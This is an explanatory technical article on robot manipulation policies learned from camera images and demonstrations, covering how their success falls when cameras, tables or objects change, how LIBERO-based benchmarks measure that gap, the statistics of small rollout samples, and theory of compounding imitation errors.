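# Robot policies learned from camera images: overfitting to training scenes and the generalisation gap

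## Learning to act from demonstrations and camera images

A robot policy is a learned function that turns what a robot observes into its next action. Many policies for manipulation (picking, placing, opening, inserting) are learned by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task a few dozen times while the system records the camera images and the person's commands. A neural network then learns to produce the commands from the images. These policies can be very reliable in the scenes where the demonstrations were recorded, but many fail when somebody moves the camera, swaps the table or shifts an object. The generalisation gap is the success rate in familiar scenes (the standard score) minus the success rate in changed ones (the shifted score).

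In one simulated task, a robot has to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. The task is part of LIBERO, a set of simulated single-arm tasks on which most developers of policies learned from camera images report results. The better policies succeed there in more than 90% of attempts. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the bottle, and the gripper went to the bottle's original position. The gripper still went there and closed when they removed the bottle altogether.

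*SynthDemo-RL* (Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues, 2026) reports results for pi-0.5, a strong recent policy, on 29 LIBERO tasks. After further training on 50 human demonstrations per task, the policy succeeded in 97.7% of attempts. When the objects were moved but the instructions stayed the same, its average success rate fell to 30.0%. It still succeeded at least 96% of the time on five of the tasks, but failed all 50 attempts on each of fifteen others.

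### From demonstrations to a policy

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task through the robot. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) built a rig in which the operator moves two small arms by hand and two larger arms copy them. Four cameras and the joint sensors record 50 times a second, so a task of 8 to 14 seconds yields 400 to 700 observation-action pairs. Fifty demonstrations give roughly ten minutes of data. Each observation includes proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joint angles and gripper position.

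Behaviour cloning treats those pairs as an ordinary supervised learning problem. For a set of demonstrations $D$ of a task with instruction $l$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t},\, l),\, a_t\big)\Big]$$

where $o_{\le t}$ stands for the observations up to time $t$, $a_t$ for the person's action at that time, and $\mathcal{L}$ for a penalty that grows as the policy's output departs from $a_t$. The average runs over the demonstrations and over nothing else. The loss contains no term for whether the task succeeds, and it puts no direct constraint on the policy's output for an image unlike those in $D$.

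Researchers must measure success separately, using rollouts. In a rollout, the policy controls the robot for one attempt, and a test determines whether the attempt succeeded. In simulation, the test is a logical condition on the state of the world, such as the top drawer being open and the bowl being inside it. The success rate over many rollouts estimates the probability that the policy meets this condition within a time limit.

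Three families of policy recur in the research. One is ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which Zhao and colleagues introduced along with their rig. It is a small network by current standards, with about 80 million parameters, and trains from scratch for each task in about five hours on one graphics card. At each query it predicts a chunk of future joint positions instead of a single step. In simulated tests, chunking raised the average success rate from 1% with single steps to 44% with chunks of a hundred steps.

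*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) turns a random sequence of actions into a usable motion by gradually removing noise. At each step, a network estimates the noise in the sequence, given the current images, and the policy subtracts part of that estimate. The network learns to do this by predicting the noise added to demonstrated actions. The method suits tasks that can be done correctly in more than one way. For example, a gripper about to push a T-shaped block can go round it on the left or the right, but the average of the two routes runs straight into the block. A diffusion policy can learn both routes and commit to one in each rollout.

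The third family, the vision-language-action (VLA) model, starts from a network already trained on images and text from the internet. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an openly available example with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 demonstrations pooled from many robots. The model divides each dimension of the robot's action into 256 bins and predicts the bin numbers as a language model predicts words. Users then normally fine-tune such a model, training it further on demonstrations of their own tasks, and the fine-tuning method makes a large difference. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) had OpenVLA output whole chunks of continuous actions in one pass, and its average success rate on LIBERO rose from 76.5% to 97.1%. The resulting model, OpenVLA-OFT, appears in many later comparisons, as do Physical Intelligence's pi-0 and its successor pi-0.5.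 The pi models generate chunks of actions by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion.

OpenVLA is nearly ninety times the size of ACT and is pretrained on far more images. But fine-tuning it on a new task still means training it to predict recorded actions from recorded images. Experiments are needed to determine whether pretraining helps a policy keep working when the scene changes.

### Two problems that share a name

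"Distribution shift" is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In imitation learning, the term covers two different problems.

In the first, the policy's own errors cause the shift. A slightly wrong action moves the arm slightly off the demonstrator's path. The next image then differs a little from those in the demonstrations, which makes the next action a little worse, and after some seconds the robot may be in a position that no demonstration shows how to recover from. Zhao and colleagues describe a robot threading one end of a velcro tie through a small loop, where an error of a few millimetres in the first grasp grows to more than ten millimetres at the insertion. Success in that task fell from 92% at the first stage to 20% at the last, though they also blame the poor visibility of a black tie on a black table. Theorists have derived bounds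 on how fast such errors compound.

The second problem is that the scene differs from training before the robot moves, for example because there is another table, another lamp or a camera on a different bracket. This problem caused the salad-dressing failure and is the subject here. It differs from drift in the first image of a rollout, which is already unfamiliar if the scene has changed. When a policy drifts, the first image comes from the same distribution as the opening images of the demonstrations, and only later images depart from the training data.

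A changed scene can also cause drift. If an unfamiliar table makes the first action a few millimetres less accurate than usual, the arm leaves the demonstrated path sooner. From then on, both the background and the arm's position in the images differ from those in the demonstrations. A rollout in a changed scene may therefore fail because the policy badly misread the scene at the start or because small errors accumulated, and the success rate does not distinguish between the two. Reducing drift does not necessarily help the policy handle changed scenes. Chunking reduces the number of decisions at which errors can occur, and another method has an expert supply the correct actions for states that the policy reached by itself, but neither gives the policy images of a new table.

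### Changes of appearance and changes of geometry

Factors of variation are features of a scene that an experimenter can change separately, such as lighting, table texture and camera position. Changes to them fall into two groups, though some common cases are hard to classify. An appearance shift, such as new wallpaper, changes how the scene looks but not its geometry, so the correct action stays the same. A geometric shift, such as a new starting pose for the arm, moves the camera, the robot or an object in a way that changes how the image relates to the correct action.

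*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classes a change as visual if it alters the distribution of initial images, and behavioural if it alters what an expert would do; a change can be both. Knocking the camera a few degrees to one side would count as visual only, because the bottle and the robot have not moved and the arm should make the same motion as before. By the definition used here, it is a geometric shift, because the same spot on the table now appears at a different place in the image. The paper's robot trials give some support for this classification. Policies generally coped better with purely visual changes than with behavioural ones, and camera viewpoint was the exception.

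A taller table is a geometric change under either scheme, since the gripper has to stop higher, but it usually looks different too. Earlier reports found that policies struggled on new kitchen countertops. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* that the cause could have been the counter's appearance or its height. They varied the table's position and height only in simulation, where they could do so without changing anything else.

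An added distractor, meaning an object that plays no part in the task, can be either an appearance shift or a geometric one. A mug at the back of the table is an appearance shift, but the same mug between the gripper and the bottle is a geometric shift because it forces a detour. Gao and colleagues likewise separate distractors from clutter that affects the motion. Benchmarks do not always separate such cases. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has an "objects layout" category that includes both added objects and moved targets. When the paper splits the category, several models perform only slightly worse with added objects but much worse with moved targets, a difference that a single layout score would have obscured.

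Moving the target is a geometric change. The table and background look as they did in every demonstration, but the reach that went with that view is now wrong. A policy that had really learnt to find the bottle in the image could keep using the same rule after the bottle moved. If the camera moved instead, even that policy would need a new rule or some way of working out where the camera now was.

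Changes to the instruction's wording belong to neither group. Several of the same benchmarks also test these changes, which matter here mainly as evidence of what a policy relies on.

### What a standard evaluation contains

In *LIBERO*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced a benchmark for studying lifelong learning, in which a robot should learn tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones or starting each new one from scratch. Its 130 tasks are grouped into suites. In each of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, the robot must put a bowl on a plate, choosing between two identical bowls by their positions. LIBERO-Object has a different object to pick and place in each task, while LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their arrangement the same but changes the goal. LIBERO-Long has ten longer tasks. Liu and colleagues were interested in the shift from one task to the next in the sequence.

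Developers now drop the sequence and train on demonstrations of all ten tasks in a suite, as Kim and colleagues do, or on all four suites at once, and then test on the same tasks. Layouts, objects and goals vary from task to task, but every test task has its own demonstrations in the training set. The suites' names can mislead readers about this. *Libra-VLA* (2026), for instance, presents the suites as distribution shifts that test different facets of generalisation.

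In the procedure described by *ELMO* (2026), the simulator puts the scene into one of the benchmark's specified starting states and lets the objects settle for ten steps. The policy then acts until it meets the success condition or reaches the step limit, which is 280 for Spatial and Object, 300 for Goal, and 520 for Long. Fifty rollouts per task is common, and *PAIR* (2026) uses that number. According to *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), the step limits are just above the length of the longest demonstration, with as few as fifteen steps to spare on LIBERO-Long. A policy that misses its first grasp may therefore count as a failure even if it would have succeeded on the second.

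The starting states differ very little. In the example scene file that Liu and colleagues print, the bowl and the plate can each start anywhere in a square five centimetres wide (taking the simulator's unit to be the metre), the cabinet can start anywhere in a square two centimetres wide, and the starting orientations of all three are fixed. Zhou and colleagues state formally that the instruction, visual background, set of objects and success condition are identical in training and test, and that only the initial arrangement changes, by a small amount.

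Zhou and colleagues found that OpenVLA and pi-0 stopped succeeding once the target had moved more than 0.2 units, and pi-0.5 at about 0.4. They describe failures at "even small offsets". If their unit is also the metre, 0.2 units is 20 centimetres, which is small to a person at a table but eight times the distance that the bowl in the example file can start from the centre of its square.

### Why the standard score cannot reveal overfitting to scenes

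A model overfits, in the ordinary sense, when it learns incidental details of its training examples instead of the pattern behind them. The usual check is to hold some examples out of training. If the error keeps falling on the training examples but rises on the held-out ones, the model has begun to memorise. Zhao and colleagues use this check when they deploy the version of ACT with the lowest validation loss.

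LIBERO's evaluation is a valid held-out set in this sense. Kingetsu and colleagues compared the starting states on three suites and found that no human demonstration begins from any of the 50 states reserved for testing, although both sets come from the same distribution. A policy that could only replay exact trajectories, without adjusting for the bowl's position, should therefore score lower.

Tests in the training scenes also don't reveal overfitting to those scenes. Suppose one policy finds the bottle in the image and reaches for it, while another reaches for the part of the table where the bottle always stands and makes a small correction at the end. The second relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the demonstrated action in the training data without determining the right one. The shortcut works equally well in the held-out demonstrations and test rollouts because they come from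 the same scenes, so the two policies can have the same validation loss and success rate. Running a thousand rollouts instead of fifty would measure that success rate more precisely but would not distinguish the policies.

Model selection does not prevent overfitting to the training scenes either. Liu and colleagues test each policy every five epochs (passes through the training data) and keep the version with the most successes. Kim and colleagues test every 50,000 training steps and report the best result. Both choose by performance in the familiar scenes, so if two versions tie at 97%, neither method favours the one that would still work if the camera moved.

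A larger dataset removes this difficulty only for the factors that vary within it. Xie and colleagues studied a real robot trained on over 115,000 demonstrations, with more than 100 objects, three tables and three locations. All the demonstrations used the same camera orientation, so testing on a sample held back from them could not measure how the robot performs with a different one.

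## How the gap between familiar and changed scenes is measured

To measure how far a policy has overfitted to its training scenes, experimenters run a second set of rollouts in scenes that differ from the demonstrations in a known way. The gap they measure depends on which changes they chose, how large they made them, how many rollouts they ran, and settings that papers often leave out.

### The gap and the relative drop

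Xie and colleagues write the gap for a single factor $F$ as

$$P_T - P_F$$

where $P_T$ is the standard score and $P_F$ is the shifted score when only $F$ changes. In Factor World, their simulated test suite, they draw 100 new values of a factor and run the policy in the 100 resulting scenes. The main alternative is the relative drop,

$$\frac{P_T - P_F}{P_T}$$

which is the fraction of the original success rate that the change removes.

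The gap and the relative drop can both be smaller for a worse policy. Suppose one policy scores 60% in familiar scenes and 30% in changed ones, and another scores 90% and 35%. The first has the smaller gap and relative drop, but the second succeeds more often in both settings. This also happens with real policies. When Fei and colleagues changed the layout of objects in LIBERO, the score of pi-0-FAST (a version of pi-0 that outputs its actions as discrete tokens) fell less than that of OpenVLA-OFT but was still lower.

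| Policy | Standard score | Shifted score | Gap (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example A | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Invented example B | 90 | 35 | 55 | 61% |
| pi-0-FAST, new layouts | 85.5 | 70.3 | 15.2 | 18% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, new layouts | 97.1 | 77.1 | 20.0 | 21% |

A gap can also shrink because the policy gets worse in the familiar scene, and the gap alone doesn't show this. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, fine-tuned pi-0.5 on LIBERO demonstrations filmed from one fixed camera. It scored 91.1% with the camera in place and 16.8% with the camera moved. When they fine-tuned it on publicly available data from moved cameras instead, the scores were 78.7% and 74.7%. The gap fell from 74.3 points to 4.0, but 12.4 points of that drop came from lower success in the familiar view.

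### Floor and ceiling effects

Because success rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, the gap no longer measures robustness near either limit. In Fei and colleagues' camera tests, the model UniVLA's success rate fell from 95.2% to 4.3%, and WorldVLA's fell from 79.1% to 0.3%. Both policies almost always fail once the camera moves, but UniVLA's gap is 12 points larger because its success rate was higher before the move.

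The relative drop corrects for the starting success rate but becomes erratic when that rate is low. A policy that goes from two successes in 20 rollouts to one has lost half its success rate because of a single rollout. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark of 28 tasks for one or two arms, therefore leaves tasks out of its averages if the policy succeeds less than 10% of the time without any change. This steadies the averages but drops the hardest tasks, and two policies may be averaged over different tasks.

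Reporting the gap as an absolute or a relative fall can change the headline figure a great deal. For pi-0.5 on the two-armed tasks, Morgan and colleagues report the effect of paraphrasing the instruction both as a fall of 24.0 and as a relative fall of 63.6%. If the first figure is in percentage points, as their plot of unnormalised changes suggests, it cannot be an average over all twelve two-armed tasks, because the policy's mean success rate on those tasks was only 12.6% before the paraphrasing.

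At the other limit, ABot-M0, a policy that *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluates, succeeded in all 500 of its LIBERO-Object rollouts. A test on which every policy scores close to 100% cannot separate them, whether the scenes are familiar or changed. If experimenters change the lamp so slightly that every policy still succeeds, a gap near zero is little evidence of how the policies would perform under a stronger lamp.

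### Measuring two changes at once

A new home differs from the training scene in many ways together, so it matters whether the effects of separate changes add up. Xie and colleagues compare the success rate under two changes, $P_{AB}$, with the success rate under the more damaging of the two alone:

$$\frac{P_{AB} - \min(P_A, P_B)}{\min(P_A, P_B)}$$

A value of zero means that adding the milder change did not reduce success further. On Xie and colleagues' real robot, the policy succeeded 52.8% of the time with new table textures alone and 55.6% with new textures and new backgrounds, so the measure is about +5%. For new textures and new distractors, it is about −5%. If each combination had 36 rollouts, as the percentages suggest, both results differ from texture alone by one rollout. In simulation, 16 of the 21 pairs fell between −6% and +6%, and Xie and colleagues concluded that most pairs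 do not compound.

Fei and colleagues reach a gloomier conclusion with a different measure. They define a "compositionality gap" as a covariance between the two changes among successful rollouts. Write $s_{00}$ for the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ for the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ for the rate with both. Their definition then simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}$$

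This is zero when $s_{11}/s_{00}$ equals the product of $s_{10}/s_{00}$ and $s_{01}/s_{00}$, so in the neutral case each change removes its usual fraction of whatever success is left. If a policy always succeeds in familiar scenes, and succeeds 90% of the time under one change alone and 60% under another alone, the neutral result under both changes is 54% by Fei and colleagues' measure and 60% by Xie and colleagues'. A result of 57% would count as a favourable interaction by the first measure and as slight compounding by the second.

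Fei and colleagues found consistently negative gaps for OpenVLA-OFT over 2,000 trials per condition, so success under two changes together was lower than even the product of the success rates under each change alone. This is compatible with Xie and colleagues' result if one change is nearly harmless by itself. For example, if the two changes leave success at 99% and 60% separately and 58% together, $\Delta$ is negative but Xie and colleagues' measure is only about −3%. The two studies also tested different policies, so neither settles how other policies would behave.

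### Which changes a test includes

There is no standard list of changes to test, so a ranking of factors by difficulty covers only those its designers chose to vary. Fei and colleagues compare the factors covered by seven simulated benchmarks, including their own. All seven change the layout of objects, but only three move the camera and only two vary the robot's starting pose. Xie and colleagues built the arm's starting pose into Factor World but left it out of their study because a user can usually keep it fixed. Fei and colleagues included it and found it to be one of the two most damaging factors.

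The grouping of factors also matters, since papers often report one average per group. Gao and colleagues let a change belong to two groups, whereas Morgan and colleagues put most of their 19 changes into just one of three groups (visual, language and action). A condition that applies everything together falls outside these groups. Their visual group includes both camera position and table colour, so its average mixes a geometric shift with appearance shifts. Their action group includes object size and randomised starting positions.

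The measured gap also depends on the size of each change. In Factor World, the gap for camera and table positions roughly doubled as Xie and colleagues widened the range of positions in steps from 2.5 to 7.5 centimetres in either direction. The camera tests in LIBERO-Plus range from a turn of 2 degrees to a doubling of the camera's distance. Huang and colleagues split these tests into three kinds, and their fixed-camera policy succeeded 45.7% of the time when the camera turned on the spot, 13.2% when it moved around the scene and 1.1% when its distance changed. Because 992 of the 1,599 tests move the camera around the scene, the policy's overall camera score was 16.8%, rather than the 20.0% that equal weights would have given.

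LIBERO-Plus also assigns its tests to five difficulty levels, which Fei and colleagues set by how often four existing models succeeded. Tests on the fifth level are those on which these models succeeded least often, and they do not necessarily involve larger physical changes. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *SimpleMemVLA* that their policy's success rate fell from 90.5% on the first level to 56.3% on the last.

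### How far chance can move a success rate

Rollouts on real robots are slow, and many studies run only a few dozen per condition. Xie and colleagues ran 12 for each new value of a factor, two on each of six picking tasks. Their success rate of 52.8% with three new table textures corresponds to 19 successes in 36 rollouts, and their 45.8% with two new camera orientations corresponds to 11 in 24.

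A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit such a count reasonably well. For a success rate $\hat p$ over $n$ rollouts, the Wilson interval, which behaves well for small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. It runs from 37% to 68% for the textures and from 28% to 65% for the camera. The difference between the two rates is 7 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −19 to +33. These trials alone cannot show which factor is harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the experimenters would need about 800 rollouts for each factor, and their entire real-robot study, covering every factor and training method, used 1,440.

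The same data can support coarser comparisons. With new backgrounds, 32 of 36 trials succeeded (88.9%), a rate 36 points higher than with new table textures. The interval for that difference is roughly 17 to 55 points, so the ordering of the two is fairly reliable.

The uncertainty in a gap includes the uncertainty in the score for unchanged scenes as well as the score for changed ones. Xie and colleagues report 91.7% success in unchanged scenes. If that was 11 successes in 12 trials, the number they ran for each changed condition, the 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 99%.

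Large samples are easy to collect in simulation. ABot-M0, the policy in *RoboSeed*, succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 rollouts on standard LIBERO (95% confidence interval 95.9% to 97.4%) and 8,027 of 10,030 on LIBERO-Plus (79.2% to 80.8%). The gap is 16.7 percentage points, plus or minus 1.1.

But these calculations treat rollouts as independent, and rollouts of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ImageWAM, a policy built on an image-editing model, with a version they had trained differently. Over 2,000 matched LIBERO rollouts, the new version scored 3.85 points higher. To account for the dependence between rollouts, they resampled the 40 tasks, keeping each task's rollouts together, and obtained a 95% interval of 1.0 to 7.4 points. Treating the 2,000 pairs of rollouts as independent would have given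 about 2.6 to 5.1. The narrower interval may suit a claim about those 40 tasks, but a claim about manipulation tasks in general should rest on something closer to the wider one. The same caution applies to Xie and colleagues' six picking tasks.

Yu and colleagues matched the rollouts by running both policies from the same starting states, so they could set aside the 1,839 cases in which both succeeded or both failed. Of the remaining 161, the new version alone succeeded in 119 and the original alone in 42. If each policy were equally likely to be the one that succeeded, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about one in a billion by McNemar's test. This test also treats the cases as independent, so the interval from resampling tasks is a more cautious guide to the size of the advantage.

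Neither method's interval covers the variation in scores between networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. When Yu and colleagues trained their version of ImageWAM three times, its LIBERO-Plus scores ranged from 79.5% to 80.4%, which is too little variation to explain the improvement over the original's 65.3%. However, they had chosen this version as the best of several scored on the same benchmarks, and choosing the highest score tends to favour versions that did well partly by chance.

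### One benchmark, several protocols

Comparing scores from different papers adds problems that more rollouts cannot fix. LIBERO-Plus is a good example because many developers report a single total score on it. According to *DIVA* (2026), the official procedure is to train only on standard LIBERO demonstrations and run each of the 10,030 variants once. The number of variants per factor ranges from 1,076 for background textures to 1,601 for sensor noise.

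These unequal numbers affect the total. Yin and colleagues pool all the rollouts, which gives their policy 78.4%, whereas the plain average of its seven factor scores would be 79.9%. For UniVLA the pooled total is 42.9% and the average 45.8%. The plain average tends to be higher because many policies do comparatively well on lighting and background, which have the fewest variants and so count for less in the pooled total. Papers do not always make clear which total they use. *LoopVLA* (2026) reports "the overall average across all dimensions", which most naturally means the plain average but could also mean the pooled total.

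Some developers run only part of the benchmark. Yu and colleagues ran a random 15% of each suite once, a total of 1,506 variants. At a success rate of 65%, the sampling error is about 2.4 points either way, compared with 0.9 for the full set. They measured a 55.3% success rate for FastWAM, a policy built on a video generator, while Yin and colleagues list it at 51.5% on all 10,030 variants. Chance would seldom produce a difference that large, so the two evaluations may have used different trained versions or settings. Comparisons within Yu and colleagues' results are safer because they tested every policy on the same variants.

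For every factor except language, the official instruction ends with a leftover tag from the variant's name, such as "table 1". Yin and colleagues leave the tag in when they pass the instruction to the policy. A test labelled as a change of lighting therefore also changes the instruction slightly, which could hurt a policy that is sensitive to wording but would not affect one that ignores instructions. Removing the tag makes it a different test. Yin and colleagues also stop a rollout on the Spatial variants after 220 steps, whereas *ELMO* allows 280 on the standard Spatial tasks.

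The wrist camera has a larger effect. LIBERO-Plus moves only the camera that watches the scene, so a policy that also has a camera on its wrist keeps one familiar view. In Fei and colleagues' tests under camera changes, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% with the wrist view, and a version trained without it scored 16.8%. Huang and colleagues mask the wrist camera throughout to test whether the policy can cope with the moved view itself, and they warn that their scores are not comparable with ordinary LIBERO-Plus results. Both setups are reasonable, since someone buying a robot with a wrist camera would want results that include its view, while a researcher studying viewpoint would want it masked.

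The most important difference is whether the policy was trained on the changes. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes, and further training on them raised the score of a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 67.9% to 79.5%. ABot-M0 reached 80.0% without any such training. Only ABot-M0's result is a shifted score in the sense used here, because the demonstrations used to train the OpenVLA-OFT version covered the kinds of change in the test.

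Even a single paper can contain two scores for the same model and factor. Fei and colleagues report that a model called Nora scored 31.0% under changed lighting in their initial analysis and 45.7% in the finished benchmark, for which they had filtered and rebalanced the tests.

Mistakes in evaluation code can affect scores as much as a changed scene does. In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) reproduced the published LIBERO scores of six policies to within about two points, but only after comparing intermediate values with those from the original code. Feeding one policy, X-VLA, proprioception from the wrong source cut its success rate from 97.8% to 42%. With OpenVLA-OFT, a mismatch in how two programs represent rotations cut the LIBERO-Long score from 95% to 56%. Leaving out an undocumented crop of OpenVLA's camera image lowered its score by about 3 points. If such an error affected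 only the changed scenes, it would look like poor generalisation. Running the standard test through the same code catches many of these errors, because the resulting score should match the published one.

### Whether simulated gaps predict real ones

Most of these measurements come from simulators. To check how well the results carry over to a real robot, Morgan and colleagues rebuilt five of their single-arm tasks on one and trained one ACT policy on 60 demonstrations per task. They tested it in the unchanged scene and under six changes, with 20 rollouts for each of the 35 combinations of task and condition.

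Simulated and real success rates were loosely related. A straight line through the 35 points accounts for about half the variation (coefficient of determination $R^2 = 0.49$). On that line, the simulated rate is 0.86 times the real rate plus 15.1 percentage points, so a task with 40% success on the robot has about 50% success in simulation. Some of the scatter must come from the small number of real rollouts. Ten successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from 30% to 70%, so even a perfect simulator would not have produced an $R^2$ of 1.

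Simulation and hardware seem to agree better on relative changes. When Morgan and colleagues divided each success rate by the rate in the unchanged scene, the two differed by 12.3 points on average. If that average includes the unchanged scenes, where the difference is zero by construction, the average for the six changes alone would be about 14 points. With an error of this size, a simulator can still distinguish a harmless change from a disastrous one, but it cannot rank factors whose effects are within a few points of each other.

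Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that one policy, five tasks and seven conditions make a limited check. The single policy is the most serious limitation, because people mainly use benchmarks to compare policies, and this experiment cannot show whether simulation ranks them correctly. Most of the changes were also to colour and lighting. None moved the camera or randomised the starting positions of objects, and one removed the instruction, to which ACT had barely responded in simulation.

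Xie and colleagues offer a second comparison, using one policy in simulation (Factor World) and a different one on a real robot. New table textures and camera positions were among the harder factors in both. Backgrounds, however, were the easiest factor on the robot but harder than lighting and distractors in simulation. Xie and colleagues suggest that the robot's training demonstrations already contained many backgrounds. If so, a more realistic simulator would not remove the mismatch.

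Hardware results also need to be repeatable. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes a low-cost test rig with a small arm, fixed cameras and a box that controls the lighting. Someone new to the project built a second rig elsewhere from written instructions, and the same policies achieved comparable success rates on it. The check used only the five familiar and three changed tasks with the highest success rates, so it doesn't show how well results repeat in the changed scenes where policies usually fail.

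## What theory predicts about policies in changed scenes

Theory partly explains why a policy does worse in a changed scene, while a measured gap gives only the size of the loss. Some results describe how errors in single actions build up into failed tasks, and others describe how much the error in single actions can increase when the images change. Most are worst-case bounds, usually too loose to predict a success rate. They are more useful for identifying which quantities matter and which assumptions fail when somebody changes the table or moves the camera.

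### From wrong steps to failed tasks

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and at each step a policy has a probability $\varepsilon$ of choosing the wrong action in the situations that the demonstrator meets. If mistakes had no effect on later images, the policy would make $\varepsilon T$ of them on average. But a mistake moves the robot. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere that no demonstration went, and the policy gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then costs $T$ wrong steps, one at step 2 costs $T-1$, and so on. Until its first mistake the policy is still on the demonstrator's path, so the chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most $\varepsilon$. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

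$$\varepsilon T + \varepsilon (T-1) + \dots + \varepsilon = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2$$

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved this quadratic growth in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, and Yuejie Chi (2023) explains it with the same sum in the lecture notes *Imitation learning*. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the sum gives up to about five wrong steps on average, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

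A cruder model gives success rates directly. If each step independently goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and any wrong step ruins the task, the policy completes a $T$-step task with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. For a 100-step task, that is about 90% with 99.9% accuracy per step, but only about 13% with 98% accuracy. A new scene that lowers accuracy from 99.9% to 98% could thus lower the success rate by about 77 points, and someone who checked only the predicted actions might see little wrong.

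The assumption that errors at different steps are independent is doubtful in a changed scene, because the change, such as a new table, is there at every step. If the 2% of steps that go wrong all fell within 2% of the rollouts, the success rate would be 98%. In Kingetsu and colleagues' tests with moved objects, pi-0.5 almost always succeeded on five tasks and always failed on fifteen. This suggests that errors depend heavily on the task, since a single error rate for every step of every task could not produce that pattern.

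The quadratic bound assumes that any departure from the demonstrator's action is an error and that each step has a cost of at most 1. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note that the cost does grow quadratically in some tasks, but they also show when the bound is too pessimistic. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the policy's error rate is $\varepsilon$ on the states it reaches on its own, the extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $uT\varepsilon$. When an expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to the task's length.

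Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger to get a low error rate on those states. As described earlier, an expert supplies the correct actions for states that the policy reached on its own. DAgger alternates between collecting these corrections and retraining the policy on all the data so far.

The sum above still holds in a new scene if $\varepsilon$ is the error rate along the path a demonstrator would take there. But demonstrations from the old scene alone do not reveal that rate.

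### What changes when actions are continuous

Counting wrong actions makes sense for a game controller with a few buttons. But a robot arm's commands are real numbers, and a learned policy almost never reproduces the expert's command exactly, so by that count $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound is useless. For continuous actions, theorists instead measure how far the policy's action is from the expert's, and then how far the robot strays from the expert's path.

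A simple recursion shows what can happen. Let $r_t$ be the distance from the path at step $t$, let each action add an error $c$, and let the existing distance grow or shrink by a factor $g$ at each step:

$$r_{t+1} = g\,r_t + c, \qquad r_T = c\,\frac{g^T - 1}{g - 1}$$

for a robot that starts on the path. If $g$ is 0.9, the distance never exceeds $10c$. If $g$ is 1.05, it reaches about $2{,}600c$ after 100 steps, so an error of a hundredth of a millimetre per step becomes 26 millimetres. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) derives a bound of this kind in continuous time, with the policy's error along the expert's path and an amplification factor that grows exponentially. A changed scene can raise $c$ directly. It can also raise $g$, which depends partly on how the policy responds to its own deviations.

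*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that $g$ can exceed 1 even when disturbances die away both in the robot alone and in the robot under the expert's control. The paper constructs pairs of systems, each with its own expert, that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Sending no command would keep either system stable, but it would not imitate the expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well destabilises one of the two systems, and its error then grows exponentially with the length of the task.

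Simchowitz and colleagues also found that a policy can avoid exponential growth in error by being non-smooth, committing to several actions at once, or acting with randomness that depends strongly on the state. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. But if the robot is unstable without control, in some cases no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary trajectories can avoid this growth.

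Action chunking, which ACT and the pi models use, is one of these solutions. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that long enough chunks keep the error along the whole trajectory within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The proof requires the robot to be stable without feedback from the policy. An arm usually gets this stability from a low-level controller that tracks commanded positions. For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise to the expert's commands in some demonstrations but recording the commands without the noise, so that the data include the expert's corrections of small deviations.

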